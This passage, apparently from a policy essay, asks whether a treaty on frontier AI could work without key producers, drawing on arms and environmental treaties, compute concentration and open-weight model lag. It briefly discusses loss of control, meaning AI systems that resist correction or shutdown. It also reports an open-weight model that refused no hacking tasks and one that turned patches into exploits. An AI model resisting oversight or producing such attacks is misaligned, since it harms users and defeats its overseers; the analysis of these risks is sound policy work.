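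Nor does it help if states always keep their promises. In this version of the model Barrett assumes that every state obeys any treaty it joins, and the coalition still stops at four, because nothing obliges a state to join in the first place. Better verification would therefore leave much of the problem in place. Inspectors can catch a party that cheats, but they have no hold over a state that never joined. (They may still help with recruitment, if a government is staying out because it doubts that its rivals would comply.)

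Barrett's model leaves out rivalry, so its conclusions are probably too optimistic for AI. In the model, an outsider gains only the benefit that everyone shares. In a commercial or military race, it would also gain an advantage over the states that held back, so it would have even more reason to stay out.

### When one state is much larger

A model with identical states describes any arms market poorly. Suppose that one of the ten states is four times the size of each of the others, so that by holding back it loses 40 and gives every state, itself included, 12. If it joins the four smaller states in their treaty, it loses 40 and gains only 12 from its own restraint. It would do better outside even if the other nine all held back. Yet its restraint would give the ten states 120 in total, three times the large state's loss.

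The result changes if the large producer also suffers more of the harm. If each unit of restraint were worth four times as much to it as to a small state, it would gain 48 from its own restraint and give up 40, so it would hold back without any treaty. An outsider's size therefore matters less than whether its own people bear the damage. Much of the damage from guns smuggled into Mexico falls outside the country that sold them. A state that leads in AI would share in any worldwide disaster, so it has a reason for restraint that gun exporters lack, although it also has the most to lose commercially by slowing down.

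Payments can also bring in the large state. Suppose it forms a treaty with three small states, and each member receives 21 in benefits. After costs, each small state gains 11 and the large state loses 19. If each small state pays the large one 7, the large state gains 2 and each small state gains 4, twice what a small state would gain from a treaty of four small states. No member would gain by leaving, because the remaining three would no longer find restraint worthwhile.

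Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, show that in their model, well-designed payments can make a coalition of all states stable when costs and benefits are spread very unequally, even if the gains are huge. Without payments, the coalition can still be stable if the states that benefit most from restraint also face the lowest costs. Barrett (2000) thought that payments alone would barely change how much cooperation states could sustain. The 2015 result gives some reason for optimism about a treaty with one dominant producer, but only if the others can agree on who pays.

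Inequality can also produce a large treaty that achieves little. Pavlova and de Zeeuw found in *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements* that large coalitions could hold together without payments only by including countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little from it. These countries hardly contribute, so adding them brings small gains. Much of the Firearms Protocol's growth has also come from adding countries that contribute little.

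### Demanding terms or wide membership

If a demanding treaty keeps producers out, negotiators might ask for less to win more members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) set out the problem behind this choice in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a reply to scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their treaty promises even when nobody punishes violations, and who concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues suspected that states comply because most treaties require so little of them. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

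To show why depth matters, they modelled two countries that each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods and agree to lower it. Cheating becomes more tempting as the agreed cut grows, so deeper cuts need longer punishments. In their example, a two-period punishment is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

Downs and colleagues then suggested that a treaty might go deeper if it admitted only states that were unlikely to break it. This could explain why many demanding agreements have few members and why large ones tend to be shallow. But they left open whether states have to choose between a demanding treaty and a large one, writing "We do not know."

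Two years later they gave the idea a more exact form. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) illustrates it with eleven states deciding how much pollution to allow. The states are ordered from strictest to most lenient, and a vote sets one limit for all members. If every state joins, the limit preferred by the sixth state wins because that state is in the middle, but if only the five strictest join, the third state's much lower limit wins. Each lenient member therefore weakens the limit for everyone.

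Gilligan replied that this happens only because all members have to adopt the same limit. Many treaties don't require that. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, gave its members different targets. If a treaty can set a separate level for each state, a reluctant member can accept a small cut while the others keep their large ones, so the others gain nothing by leaving it out. Gilligan also pointed to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the market economies of the time. Its founders did not turn states away for being too protectionist.

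Other research suggests the choice may depend on timing. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of states struggle to agree on deep terms in a first trade agreement, but that this problem should disappear in follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* describes a choice between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lasting and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived. In that model, a coalition can also start small and grow. An agreement among a few willing states might therefore gain members later, though we can't tell from the models how long the most important producer would take to join.

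The gun treaties provide only weak evidence of a trade-off between how much a treaty requires and how many states join. The Arms Trade Treaty is more demanding than the Firearms Protocol, yet it has nearly as many parties. But neither requires as much of states as a cap on training compute would.

### Harm that adds up, and harm that one producer can cause

Leakage determines how much of the parties' cut survives, but the value of what survives depends on how the harm arises. Pollution adds up across producers. If nine of ten equal polluters halve their emissions, total emissions fall by 45%, less any leakage. The tenth polluter reduces the benefit, but the others' cuts still help in proportion to their size.

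Other harms depend on the single least restrained producer. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, as when a flood comes through the lowest part of a sea wall, however high the neighbours have built theirs. If one company anywhere sells a dangerous product that buyers need to buy only once, it makes little difference that nine others have stopped. Their stopping can still delay the harm if the outsider needs some years to learn how to make the product, but not if the outsider is already ahead of them.

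This limits where Gilligan's answer to the trade-off applies. Separate targets work for pollution because a large cut in one country can make up for a small one in another, but that doesn't help if the danger comes from whichever state has the loosest limit. An AI agreement that let its most reluctant member train far larger models than anyone else might persuade that member to sign without reducing the danger much.

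Many risks fall between these two extremes. Suppose that ten AI developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and that their chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 18%. If nine of them cut their own risk to 0.2%, the total falls below 4%, even though the tenth developer's risk hasn't changed. When the individual risks are this small, the total is close to their sum, and a treaty with one outsider is well worth having. But if the outsider's own risk is 50%, nothing the others do can bring the total below 50%.

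A treaty that some developers stay out of also reduces risk less when all of them would fail for the same reason. Suppose the ten developers use the same method, which has a 2% chance of failing for all of them and otherwise works for all of them. If nine stop, the risk is still 2%, because the tenth would fail whenever the others would have. People who agree on how dangerous each developer is can therefore disagree about how much one outsider matters, because they differ on whether failures share a cause.

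### Where guns and AI risks belong

The harm from gun trafficking mostly grows with the number of guns that reach gangs, and a country that tightens its controls can reduce that number even if its neighbour does nothing. But traffickers choose their suppliers, and a gang that needs a few dozen rifles can get them all from the easiest place. The least restrained seller within reach therefore matters far more than its share of world exports would suggest. Old guns have a similar effect because gangs can use them instead of new ones.

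The harm from AI-enabled fraud and harassment adds up across incidents, so the parties can reduce it by making their own systems harder to abuse. Leakage could still be high, since a fraudster may be able to switch to a foreign system within minutes. A single outsider matters more for biological attacks, because a small group might need only one capable system without safeguards. If an outsider released such a system as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and copy, later restraint by other developers would not remove it from circulation.

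People disagree about how much the AI system contributes to an attack. If access to a capable model is the main obstacle for attackers, one careless developer can undo the work of all the others. If attackers also need laboratory skill and materials that are hard to get, governments can still stop them at those steps, and restraint by most developers keeps more of its value. Defenders may also have AI systems that help them detect or prepare for an attack.

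When an AI system gives a patient the wrong dose or causes a car crash, the harm usually occurs where the system is used. The total harm from such ordinary accidents is therefore mostly the sum of the harm in each country. A country that requires careful testing at home protects its own patients and drivers whether or not other states join an agreement. The exceptions are accidents that cross borders, such as a fault in software that banks in many countries depend on.

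One outsider could matter most for the risk of loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. If a single such system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, an agreement among all the other developers would only delay the catastrophe until the outsider built that kind of system. The delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to find safer methods and the outsider then adopted them.

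That conclusion depends on several disputed assumptions. One is that the first developer to reach a certain level of capability would very probably lose control of its system. If the chance is modest and differs between developers, having fewer of them take that risk lowers the total, as in the example with ten developers. Another is that nobody else could contain the outsider's system. If well-defended states with strong AI systems of their own could contain it, the danger would depend on the gap between the outsider and everyone else, and parties that stopped improving their systems might increase that danger. The outsider might also slow down if it had been racing to keep up with the parties or copying their work, or speed up if it saw a chance to take the lead.

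## Treaty rules meant to bring in reluctant producers

To bring in reluctant producers, negotiators can delay a treaty's entry into force until the main producers have joined, restrict trade with states that refuse, pay reluctant states or give them more time, or exempt whatever those states will not give up. The Firearms Protocol relies almost entirely on exemptions.

### Who has to join before a treaty starts

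Any forty states could bring the Protocol into force by joining it. Negotiators on ozone, climate and nuclear testing made entry into force depend on which states joined, with very different results.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms Protocol (2001) | Any 40 states | July 2005 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals (1987) | At least 11 states, with two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 | January 1989 |
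| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases (1997) | 55 states, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | February 2005 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All 44 states on a list | Not in force |

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under *Article 16*, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, it could start on 1 January 1989 at the earliest, and only once parties accounting for at least two-thirds of estimated 1986 global consumption had joined. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) shows how much this condition depended on the United States and the European Community. In 1986 the United States used 364,000 tonnes of the main chemicals, weighted by the damage each one does, and the Community used 343,000, out of about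 1.15 million tonnes for the twenty consumers in the report's table. Without the United States, almost all the other consumers would have had to join. The United States and the Community both joined in time for the treaty to start on 1 January 1989.

Kyoto's negotiators used a similar rule, but the largest emitter refused to join. The United States had produced about 36% of the industrialised countries' carbon dioxide in 1990, and President Bush withdrew American support in 2001. Russia had produced 17%. Without either country, the others could reach only 47%, so the treaty could not start until Russia ratified. Russia did so in November 2004, which brought the total to 61.6%, according to Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* reported that the treaty would bind its 128 parties from 16 February 2005.

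Russia used its position to bargain. In May 2004 the European Union settled terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this had improved Russia's attitude to Kyoto. Joining Kyoto also required little of Russia, because its emissions had fallen far below the 1990 level when the Soviet economy collapsed. The entry rule therefore helped to bring in a state that was already close to complying. It gave the United States no similar reason to join, because the other countries could reach 55% without it.

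The test-ban treaty's negotiators went furthest, by requiring ratification from all 44 states on a list of those with nuclear power or research reactors. *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, a page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, explains that the treaty takes effect 180 days after all of them have ratified it. Thirty years after it opened for signature, nine of those ratifications are still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, and Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

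Other states are still joining. Tonga became the 179th to ratify, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). But Tonga isn't on the list of 44, so its ratification on 7 July 2026 brought the treaty no closer to taking effect. *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) reported that governments had already warned at a conference in September 2025 that the treaty's prospects were in jeopardy. Later that year the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

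The treaty has still done some good. Only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear test explosion since 1998, and the treaty's organisation already runs a worldwide network of sensors. But states cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. This limit matters now because President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

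If a treaty takes effect only after the main producers join, a government that fears losing sales to its rivals can ratify early, knowing that it will not be bound until enough of them have joined. The Firearms Protocol's duties were too light for that fear to matter much, and a condition based on exports would have badly delayed its entry into force. On recent trade figures, parties account for between two-thirds and three-quarters of reported small-arms exports, and Germany alone accounts for about 7%. If the drafters had required parties to account for two-thirds of exports, the Protocol would probably not have taken effect before Germany ratified in 2021. If they had listed states that had to ratify first and included the United States, the Protocol would still not be in force, unless the list itself had changed American policy, which the test-ban treaty gives little reason to expect.

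### Trade limits on non-parties

The Montreal Protocol also used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Under the 1987 text of UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, each party had to stop importing CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. Rich parties could still export them to non-parties, but from 1993 they had to count those exports as their own consumption, which reduced the amount they could use at home. The amended version of *Article 4* bans the exports outright. Both versions let the parties exempt a non-party that they find to be following the treaty's rules and that reports its data.

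The limits also applied to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosol cans. Parties drew up a list of these products and had until May 1993 to stop importing them from non-parties. They also promised to consider a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing any. Such a ban could have covered a large part of the electronics trade, because manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with CFCs.

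South Korea is the best evidence that these limits brought in members. Its factories made 36% of the CFCs and similar chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% a year later, so it could probably have become self-sufficient outside the treaty. Early estimates also put the cost of switching to other chemicals far above the aid it could expect. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the trade rules threatened its access to American and European buyers. It joined in 1992, apparently in response to that threat. A year later the treaty's technical panel advised against banning goods made with CFCs, because inspectors often couldn't tell how a factory had cleaned a circuit board, and the parties dropped the idea.

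The trade limits put more pressure on outsiders as membership grew, because each new party left them with fewer places to buy and sell. The treaty had 163 parties by September 1997 and reached universal ratification in 2009, according to the WTO. But trade limits alone did not achieve this. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, when the parties agreed to create a fund to help them. The OECD concluded that nobody could separate the effect of the trade limits from that of the money and other incentives.

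Cheap substitutes are a strong rival explanation. DuPont, the main American producer, announced in October 1986 that alternatives could be on the market in volume within five years, given suitable incentives. Many firms saved money, though industry had predicted high costs. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year on cleaning by changing how it made circuit boards, and cheaper aerosol propellants saved American consumers an estimated $165 million a year. Once the large manufacturers were abandoning CFCs, a country that stayed out of the treaty risked being left with an obsolete industry.

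The United States also supported the treaty from the start. It had banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978 and then pressed for international controls. *An International Climate Success Story*, by the Climate Leadership Council, an American group that campaigns for climate policy, points out that the first 46 countries to ratify included all the major producers, among them the United States, France, Germany and Japan. The trade limits therefore helped bring in later joiners, such as South Korea, but never tested whether other countries can force the largest producer to join.

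The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closer to meeting that test. Rautenbach and Kumar explain in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* that it sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and their ordinary uses. Parties may not send Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, to non-parties. Schedule 2 includes chemicals with some commercial uses, such as one for dyeing textiles. Parties had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties from 29 April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts, for plastics and cement among other things. Parties may still sell those to a non-party if its government certifies who will use them and for what peaceful purpose, and that nobody will resell them.

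This meant that American chemical companies would face the restrictions if their government stayed out. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's lobby, supported ratification. It estimated that the restrictions could put $600 million a year at risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC*. On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, and the United States became the 75th state to ratify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The treaty took effect five days after the vote.

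Opponents of ratification also thought the trade limits had influenced the industry. Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that the industry's lobby might be supporting the treaty because its members would face stricter export limits if the Senate rejected it, and because they hoped to sell more chemicals to countries such as Iran. Since both sides accepted that the limits affected the lobby, they probably did. It is harder to say whether the lobby changed enough votes to matter. The treaty passed with seven more votes than it needed with all senators voting, and it had other advantages, since Republican presidents had negotiated and signed it and US law already required the destruction of most of the country's chemical weapons.

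The deadline probably helped too. The convention needed only 65 ratifications, from any countries, and already had them, so senators knew it would take effect on 29 April with or without the United States. The Firearms Protocol could also take effect without the United States, but no American company stood to lose anything when it did.

Rautenbach and Kumar, who worked for the organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, write that the convention's trade measures helped to promote universal membership. They do not test this claim, but the convention's 193 parties are at least consistent with it. Israel, Egypt and North Korea are still outside, which suggests that lost chemical sales do not outweigh a government's fears about its security.

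Unlike chemical companies with the convention, American gunmakers had no commercial reason to ask senators to support the Firearms Protocol, because it has no comparable penalty.

### Payments and extra time

Trade limits work poorly on states that trade little in the good or expect their home market to grow. India and China were in that position under the Montreal Protocol. They had nearly 40% of the world's people but used few CFCs, and they expected to need many more as families bought their first refrigerators. Both made clear they would join only if rich countries paid enough.

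The parties agreed in London in 1990 to create a fund to cover the extra cost of complying. They set its first budget, for 1991 to 1993, at $160 million, with another $80 million for India and China. The budgets through 1999 came to about $1.3 billion. Developing and rich countries each had seven seats on the committee that approved projects, and proposals needed a two-thirds majority in each group to pass, so donors could not control the money alone. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

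The fund's projects were expected to make large cuts at modest cost. By 1997 the World Bank's share, worth $250 million, was due to eliminate more than 50,000 of the roughly 200,000 weighted tonnes that developing countries still used, at about $5,000 a tonne. But the money was spent slowly. By June 1997 the UN Development Programme had spent only $62 million of the $158 million its projects were worth.

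Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person also had ten more years than rich ones to meet the limits, and their consumption could rise in the meantime. Between 1986 and 1994, China's nearly doubled and India's nearly tripled, a combined increase of about 49,000 tonnes. European Union countries cut theirs by about 303,000 tonnes over the same period. The delay therefore did fairly little damage to the ozone layer in those years, though it would have done far more if growth had continued without a final deadline.

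The extra time caused other problems. It split the world into countries with new technology and countries with old technology. African governments complained in 1997 that imports of used refrigerators were keeping them dependent on CFCs. Rich countries could also keep producing CFCs, at up to 15% of their original output, to meet developing countries' basic needs, and smugglers could hide illegal shipments among the legal ones.

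The Firearms Protocol provides far less money. Article 14 requires parties to cooperate so that states can receive training and "technical, financial and material assistance" on request, but it creates no fund and commits no party to a specific sum. A fund might have helped poor states set up registers and buy marking machines, but it would have done little to bring in the wealthy states that signed and never ratified. Two of those states, Canada and Japan, help pay for other countries' compliance.

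The Protocol also doesn't give any group of states longer to comply. That probably made little difference, because extra time is an incentive to join only when states lose something by staying out. A government that needed more time could stay out until it was ready, as Germany did for nineteen years, without losing trade or money.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's three-year wait before the Schedule 2 ban worked differently because it delayed the penalty. Governments that were slow to ratify knew the date and had time to finish before their companies lost sales. The same arrangement might have suited the British and Japanese governments, which had little reason to hurry, but the Protocol had no penalty to delay.

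### Exemptions

An exemption can persuade a state to join without costing anyone money, but it also reduces what the state has agreed to do. The Montreal Protocol's exemptions mostly stayed small. After phasing out CFCs, rich countries could still use limited amounts for a few purposes, including medical needs, laboratory work and solid rocket motors. The parties had to agree on which uses were essential and review them periodically, so a producer couldn't keep an exemption just by declaring that it needed one.

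The parties could also tighten the treaty quickly, which let negotiators accept a weak first agreement. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998, but by 1992 rich countries had committed to a near-total phase-out by the end of 1995. Such a change, called an adjustment, binds every party six months after adoption, without another round of ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

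Amendments to the Firearms Protocol bind only the parties that ratify them. Under Article 19, parties could not propose an amendment until five years after the protocol took effect, and adopting one requires a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. If most parties now wanted to cover sales between governments, a state that objected could decline to ratify the amendment and keep its exemption indefinitely.

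Exempting one state can also drive away another. Kyoto set no emission targets for developing countries, which made it easy for China and India to join. But the United States, then the largest emitter, rejected the treaty in 2001, and President Bush gave the exemption as a main reason, along with the cost to the American economy. Montreal's negotiators reduced this problem by giving developing countries a later deadline instead of an exemption.

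The exemptions in the Firearms Protocol did little to bring in reluctant producers. China was slow to ratify even though the protocol excludes state sales, and the United States never signed despite the wording on national security. The negotiators narrowed the protocol's coverage without getting a commitment to join in return.

### When the outsider is the biggest customer

The Protocol's drafters could not simply have copied Montreal's trade ban, because the United States imports even more guns than it exports. It accounted for 46% of reported small-arms imports in 2019–24, according to the Small Arms Survey. The proportions were different in 2001, but the United States was already a large market for foreign gunmakers.

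A ban on selling guns to non-parties would have hurt the parties most. Brazil sends more than half of its gun exports to the United States, so it would have lost most of its foreign sales by joining. Other exporters would have had the same reason to stay out. American gunmakers would have gained, because the ban would have removed foreign rivals from their home market. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, South Korea had a reason to join, because its companies needed to sell to countries inside the treaty.

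A ban on buying from non-parties would have been more workable. American companies could have lost up to $1.5 billion a year in sales at recent prices, though that figure includes some sales to other non-parties, such as Canada, which the ban would not have covered. That prospect might have given them a reason to lobby for the Protocol, as chemical companies did for the Chemical Weapons Convention. But American gunmakers sell most of their output at home, and their customers there include voters who oppose gun treaties. A company that campaigned for the Protocol could have lost more sales to a boycott by those customers than to the ban. The ban would also have been weak at first, because few of the largest exporters and importers had joined when the Protocol took effect.

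Payments would have done even less to bring in the United States, because it could already afford to comply and money would not have eased gun owners' fears for their rights. An exemption for homemade guns would have addressed one of their real objections. However, the disclaimer in the Inter-American convention was a similar attempt at reassurance, and the Senate still had not voted on that treaty.

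The drafters could have chosen a milder option, letting parties trade with any non-party that met the treaty's main requirements, as Montreal's negotiators did, and blocking gun imports from the rest. This would have been a market-access rule, which lets foreign producers sell in a territory only if they meet its conditions. American factories already mark their guns and American officials already trace them for foreign police, so most exports could have continued. The United States would still have had little reason to join. But if a later American government had stopped answering Mexico's tracing requests, American gunmakers would have risked losing their sales to every party.

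## How making frontier AI differs from making arms

A trade penalty for staying outside the Firearms Protocol would have had little effect on the United States, partly because American companies can make all the guns they need with ordinary tools. No country, including the United States, can make frontier AI entirely on its own. The AI industry also has far fewer producers than the gun industry, and its product is much easier to copy. Some of these differences increase the damage a state can do by staying outside an agreement, and others reduce it.

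### How many producers there are

By a widely quoted estimate from the early 2000s, more than a thousand companies in about a hundred countries made small arms, parts or ammunition. The United States, the largest exporter, accounts for only 22% of reported exports.

AI production is far more concentrated than arms production. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Training of the largest models is even more concentrated. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, found that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated frontier training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. Perhaps a dozen companies do that training.

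The leakage formula can be applied to those shares, using computing power in place of output and the same illustrative elasticities as in the gun example (1 for supply and 0.5 for demand). If the United States is the only outsider, leakage is 59%, nearly double the 31% for guns. If China is the only outsider, leakage is 17%. Without the United States, the parties would also hold only 28% of the world's computing power, so they would have little to cut. Because computing power is so concentrated, an American absence would be far more damaging than it is in guns, but most other absences would be nearly harmless. Two ratifications could cover four-fifths of the world's computing power.

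Ownership of AI computing power is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

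A gunmaker usually owns its machines, so a government that wants to control production has to deal with the gunmaker. AI developers can rent computing power from cloud companies, so an AI agreement could place duties on those companies as well. They would know about a very large order before the training began. But renting also makes it easier for a developer to move. Chinese companies can already rent chips in other countries, and American cloud companies often build abroad. A state outside the agreement with cheap electricity could host training for developers from member states, unless the agreement covered what those developers did overseas.

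### Who can withhold the inputs

Many countries produce the lathes, milling machines and steel that a gun factory needs, and all three have other uses, so no government can stop another from making guns by refusing to sell to it.

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together. Each chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the die busy. Typically, an American company designs the chip and TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic die, using lithography machines that print circuits with light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced of these machines. South Korean companies make most of the memory, and TSMC usually joins it to the logic die. The chain is short of capacity at several points, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) noted,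 so a newcomer needs more than money to enter.

| Step | Main suppliers | What China has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (United States) | Huawei, three to four years behind Nvidia |
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Older machines; its own advanced ones probably only after 2030 |
| Making the logic | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, at about half TSMC's transistor density |
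| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, about two generations behind |

The Chinese entries follow Epoch AI's study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips and Nvidia's at 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so Epoch AI converted both totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would do the same arithmetic. By that measure, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, which makes Huawei's just under 4% of Nvidia's.

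Memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei's chip output. Huawei's main chip of 2025 used logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, much of it from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached similar figures of 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, using assumptions it considered very generous to Huawei.

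Chinese chips are showing signs of progress. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese company, has reported that its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 on some measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). But the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, and a company with a good design must still be able to make millions of copies. Software is another handicap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the programming tools for Chinese chips unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

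China already has the buildings and electricity to run more AI chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity there, against 56 in the United States. That is over a fifth of the worldwide capacity the paper tracks, about twice China's share of AI computing power. If more foreign chips became available, China could probably expand its computing power quickly.

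Smugglers also get chips past the barrier. Epoch AI estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of all the computing power in the country. Some of the evidence comes from comparing customs records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

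Governments can also lower the barrier themselves. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the United States licensed these Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, though the records list them as not yet shipped. If most of them are H200s, which match the H100 in raw arithmetic, they have about as much computing power as Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

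Because of the supply chain, China would do less damage by staying out of a treaty than its ambitions suggest, provided that the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all keep withholding the same exports from it. The supply chain offers much less protection if the United States stays out. The other three could in principle cut off American companies, but they rely on the United States for their security, and ASML's machines contain American parts. China also has some leverage. It supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use and has some 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption of the chip supply.

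### Copies, and the time a treaty could gain

Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, despite having a seventh of America's computing power. They release many of their best models with open weights.

Someone who wants a thousand guns has to obtain a thousand separate objects. An AI developer trains a model once, at great expense, and can then copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for almost nothing. Running the largest models still takes costly servers, so at first only organisations with money can make full use of a copy. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year.

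A laboratory also can't make people keep a model's safeguards once they have downloaded its weights. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks in one evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its successor, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

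The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones roughly indicates how much time an agreement would gain if it bound only the leading developers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

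The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

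Public tests may understate how far the followers lag, because developers can tune their models to questions they have already seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

To turn a lag into a delay, suppose that the leading developers stop improving their models and the outsiders carry on from L months behind. Take some capability that the leaders would have reached m months after they stopped. The outsiders still have L + m months of work to do at their old pace. If they now work at r times that pace, the agreement delays the capability's first appearance by this many months:

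delay = (L + m)/r − m

If the outsiders keep their pace (r = 1), the delay is L, however far off the capability was. If they slow down, the delay also depends on m.

| Lag when the leaders stop | Outsiders keep their pace | Outsiders at half pace, capability due at once | Outsiders at half pace, capability due in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 26 months |

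It is uncertain how fast companies outside an agreement would advance if the leaders stopped. Followers can learn a lot from leaders by training on a stronger model's answers, hiring its developers' staff, and avoiding methods that others have shown to fail. With nobody ahead of them and few chips, they might slow down sharply. But customers, investors and researchers might move to whichever companies were still allowed to advance. If outsiders who were three months behind sped up by a quarter, the agreement would not delay a capability that the leaders would otherwise have reached in a year.

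Three to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate, and the delay would exceed a year only if the outsiders depended heavily on copying. Unreleased models could change the figure in either direction. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private, which would make the leaders' true advantage longer if the outsiders had no similar unreleased models. But an outsider may also withhold its best model, in which case the open-weight lag overstates how far behind it is.

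This delay applies to the first system with a given capability. The open-weight version would have followed some months later anyway, and if the outsiders keep their pace, the agreement does not change when it arrives. An agreement limited to the leaders could therefore delay a disaster that begins with the most advanced model, but it would do nothing about criminals who wait for a free download. Because models can be copied, the harm from that kind of misuse depends on the least restrained producer, so one non-party with a capable developer is nearly as damaging as several.

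### A slow treaty and a fast industry

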